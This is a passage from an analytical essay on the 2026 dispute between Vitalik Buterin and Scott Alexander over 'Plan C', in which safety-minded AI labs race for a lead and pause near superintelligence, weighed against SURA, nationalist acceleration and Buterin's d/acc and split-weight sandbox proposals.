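Buterin (2026) responded on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA*, with some pain, because Alexander had been one of his heroes since his teens. He compared Alexander's description of Plan C with a post by Suhail Doshi, the entrepreneur who had opposed pacing by law. He found Doshi's tone "openly domineering and jingoistic" and Alexander's wise and careful. But he argued that the two plans are functionally the same, because both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

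Buterin thinks the reasoning behind Plan C conflicts with what most people would want, whatever they expect from AI. If AI is going to be about as important as the industrial revolution, it is natural to want to share it with all of humanity, so that a few people in one country can't decide who becomes a second-class citizen. If superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, it is natural to be horrified that anyone is building it at full speed.

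Buterin's main argument is moral and comes from Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s, Alexander urged people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He favoured "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because it is easier to find strong evidence for a true claim, whereas violence works equally well for either side. Buterin wants people to consider that their opponents may have equally good grounds for believing they are right. If so, a person who fights ruthlessly for a good cause can do as much damage as a selfish one.

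A lead in AI seems to be a symmetric weapon, because it gives power to whoever has it, and every lab can tell itself that it is the responsible one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin fears that several groups would adopt Plan C at once and race each other. Each might treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public.

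Buterin explains the change in Alexander, and in the AI scene around San Francisco, as a move from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, a large coalition looks for terms that most of the world could accept, while a small one tries to make sure that people it trusts will win. Protecting a lead makes this worse because it encourages secrecy and trust in fewer and fewer people. A smaller coalition also has a practical disadvantage, as the table above shows, because it has less time to work on alignment.

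### Which rule everyone should follow

Buterin's argument from universal rules is weaker than he makes it sound, because the result depends on how we describe the rule. "Race if you think you are the good guys" would be a disaster if everyone followed it. But Alexander could describe his rule as "seek a mutual pause, and don't surrender if you can't get one". If everyone sincerely followed that rule, there would be a mutual pause. SURA would also work well if everyone followed it, since nobody would build the dangerous AI.

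Both rules can fail when only some people follow them. Under SURA, the people who care most about safety leave, and those who care less carry on. Under Alexander's rule, a lab can race without seeking a pause and blame the others for refusing one. This second failure seems more likely, because seeking a pause takes little effort if nobody checks how hard a lab tried. After the July petition, almost all of the signatories' companies kept racing.

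### Alexander's answer

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on Twitter. Alexander repeated that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but said he had never suggested that people who try and fail to reach a fair bargain should then pressure the better side to surrender.

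He compared SURA to asking good citizens to stop supporting the less bad of two political parties, or asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He wants a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He also hates Twitter but stays on it, because bad people would dominate it if good people left.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can seize power before a worse country does. Pace thinks a government that stopped the worse group should not reward the other.

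The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side adds to the danger. Voting for the less bad party doesn't bring the worse one closer to power, and a Ukrainian soldier doesn't strengthen Russia's army. Pace's comparisons are better on this point, because an AI lab that races pushes its competitors to hurry, its discoveries may help them, and its own model might be the one that kills everyone.

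But Pace's examples usually include a government strong enough to stop both groups. Plan C is for a world where nobody has managed to stop the race, so these examples leave out the problem Alexander is addressing. A closer comparison would be a militia with decent aims deciding whether to disarm in a country with no working government. Most people would want it to keep some weapons but would be very suspicious of a plan to seize the capital.

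### Whether the two plans are the same

Alexander's plan and nationalist acceleration ask for much the same thing today, and differ later.

| | Plan C | Nationalist acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| What to do now | Build the most capable AI and widen the lead | Build the most capable AI and widen the lead |
| Whom to beat | Developers who care less about alignment | Foreign countries, above all China |
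| When to stop | On the brink of superintelligence, for as long as the lead lasts | Usually no planned stop |
| Response to a reliable offer of a global pause | Accept it | Refuse it, if the aim is to dominate |
| Who should benefit | Humanity, by surviving | The country that wins |

These differences are large, so Buterin exaggerates when he calls the plans basically the same. Some plans do fall between them. Aschenbrenner's, which Buterin had contrasted with his own hardware pause, is nationalist but has a purpose beyond winning.

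Buterin's claim is much stronger when we consider what rivals can observe. A Chinese lab can see that an American company is getting further ahead, but it can't see whether the company intends to stop, and it would be reckless to assume so. The lab therefore speeds up, just as it would if the company were racing for nationalist reasons, and this shortens the company's planned pause.

A company that intends to stop may also change its mind. By the time it is close to building superintelligence, it will have investors who expect a return, a government that wants the technology, and staff who have spent years trying to win. Its lead may be only three weeks. Even people who sincerely meant to stop will then be strongly tempted to decide that the model is safe enough.

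Plan C could also end up favoring the labs' own countries, even if it begins with concern for all of humanity. EconoTimes reports Buterin's complaint that the major labs' plans to share the gains from AI still focus on those countries and include no enforceable arrangement for the rest of the world.

### Buterin's alternatives

Buterin proposes spreading defensive tools widely, in line with d/acc, instead of relying on one trusted winner. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights between several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation held the complete set. If the model couldn't run without every part, each jurisdiction could stop it. That would make a secret takeover harder, but the model would probably run more slowly than a competitor's model with all its weights in one building.

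Buterin sympathizes with labs in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, even though some Americans call them "distillation attackers". Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Buterin thinks open weights can protect countries that would otherwise depend on a few foreign firms. Open weights are a threat to Plan C because they help trailing companies catch up.

Buterin demands less of individual workers than his dispute with Alexander suggests. He presents quitting and speaking out as one option for people who think frontier development is too dangerous, along with moving to work that purely benefits society or leaving the field quietly. He doesn't defend SURA as Alexander defined it, since that definition allows only one ethical course.

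Buterin's proposals don't fully answer Alexander's question about what to do if a reckless lab is a few months from superintelligence. Better defences might contain a weak system, but Buterin has conceded for years that they wouldn't stop a much stronger one. Alexander has a plan for that situation, although it may well fail. Buterin's plan is more likely to prevent the winner of the race from becoming a dictator, whereas Alexander's relies largely on the winner's good character.

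### Earlier charges against the labs

Critics had already called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". The label fits some of their conduct, since several of them helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI before founding a competing lab. But it fits their stated beliefs badly, because few accelerationists would ask, as Amodei has, for a law that let the government block their own training runs. According to Alexander's history, the safety community's conventional plan when Anthropic began included a safety-minded lab near the front of the race, so the founders didn't need to become accelerationists to start one.

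Hendrycks's charge in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) is more serious because it concerns what people at the labs want. He criticizes utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

Utilitarians have reason to hurry only if they also believe that AIs that replaced us would be happy. Without that assumption, Bostrom counted every possible future life in 2003 and favoured safety over speed. Suppose a good future with humans is worth 100 units, and one in which happy AIs have replaced us is worth 90. Human extinction then loses 10 units, instead of the 100 it would lose if the AIs felt nothing. Someone with these values could accept a risk that Alexander would consider insane.

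Hendrycks's charge and Buterin's therefore need different evidence. To support Hendrycks's, we would have to know how many people at the labs hold both beliefs and let those beliefs affect their decisions. Hubinger's post is some evidence against it, since Hubinger treats the possible death of all humans as a reason for alarm. Buterin's charge could be true even of a company where nobody wanted AI to replace us.

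### The same conduct from different beliefs

Two people can support an AI race for opposite reasons when the option they disagree about isn't available. Alexander would rank a global pause first, a lead for the careful labs second and a lead for the reckless ones last. A nationalist would rank an American lead above a global pause. As long as a global pause isn't available, both will support a careful American lab that is ahead. They would disagree if China offered a pause that inspectors could verify. Safety advocates' support for racing therefore isn't evidence that they have changed their minds about the danger.

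Racing for the sake of safety also isn't common ground in any useful sense. An action at the fourth level of agreement requires both sides to give something up, but a lead brings a lab money, staff and influence. People are especially likely to find ways to justify conduct that benefits them this much.

An accelerationist argument has appeared on LessWrong, the safety camp's own forum, where wolajacy reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to argue that if no one builds superintelligence, everyone dies. By early December, the essay had a reader score of about 10, compared with 515 for Alexander's and 438 for Irving's. Scores are a rough guide to readers' views, since they also reflect an author's fame and how long a post has been up. These scores suggest that many LessWrong readers take both sides of the dispute over Plan C seriously, and that far fewer favor acceleration for its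 own sake.

Anthropic's position is still hard to classify. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But he also rejects a pause, which Plan C requires. A lab that meant to follow Plan C could say now which capabilities would trigger the pause and which competitors it would pause with, and let outside evaluators report whether it kept its word. A company that only wanted to win would have little reason to accept these constraints.
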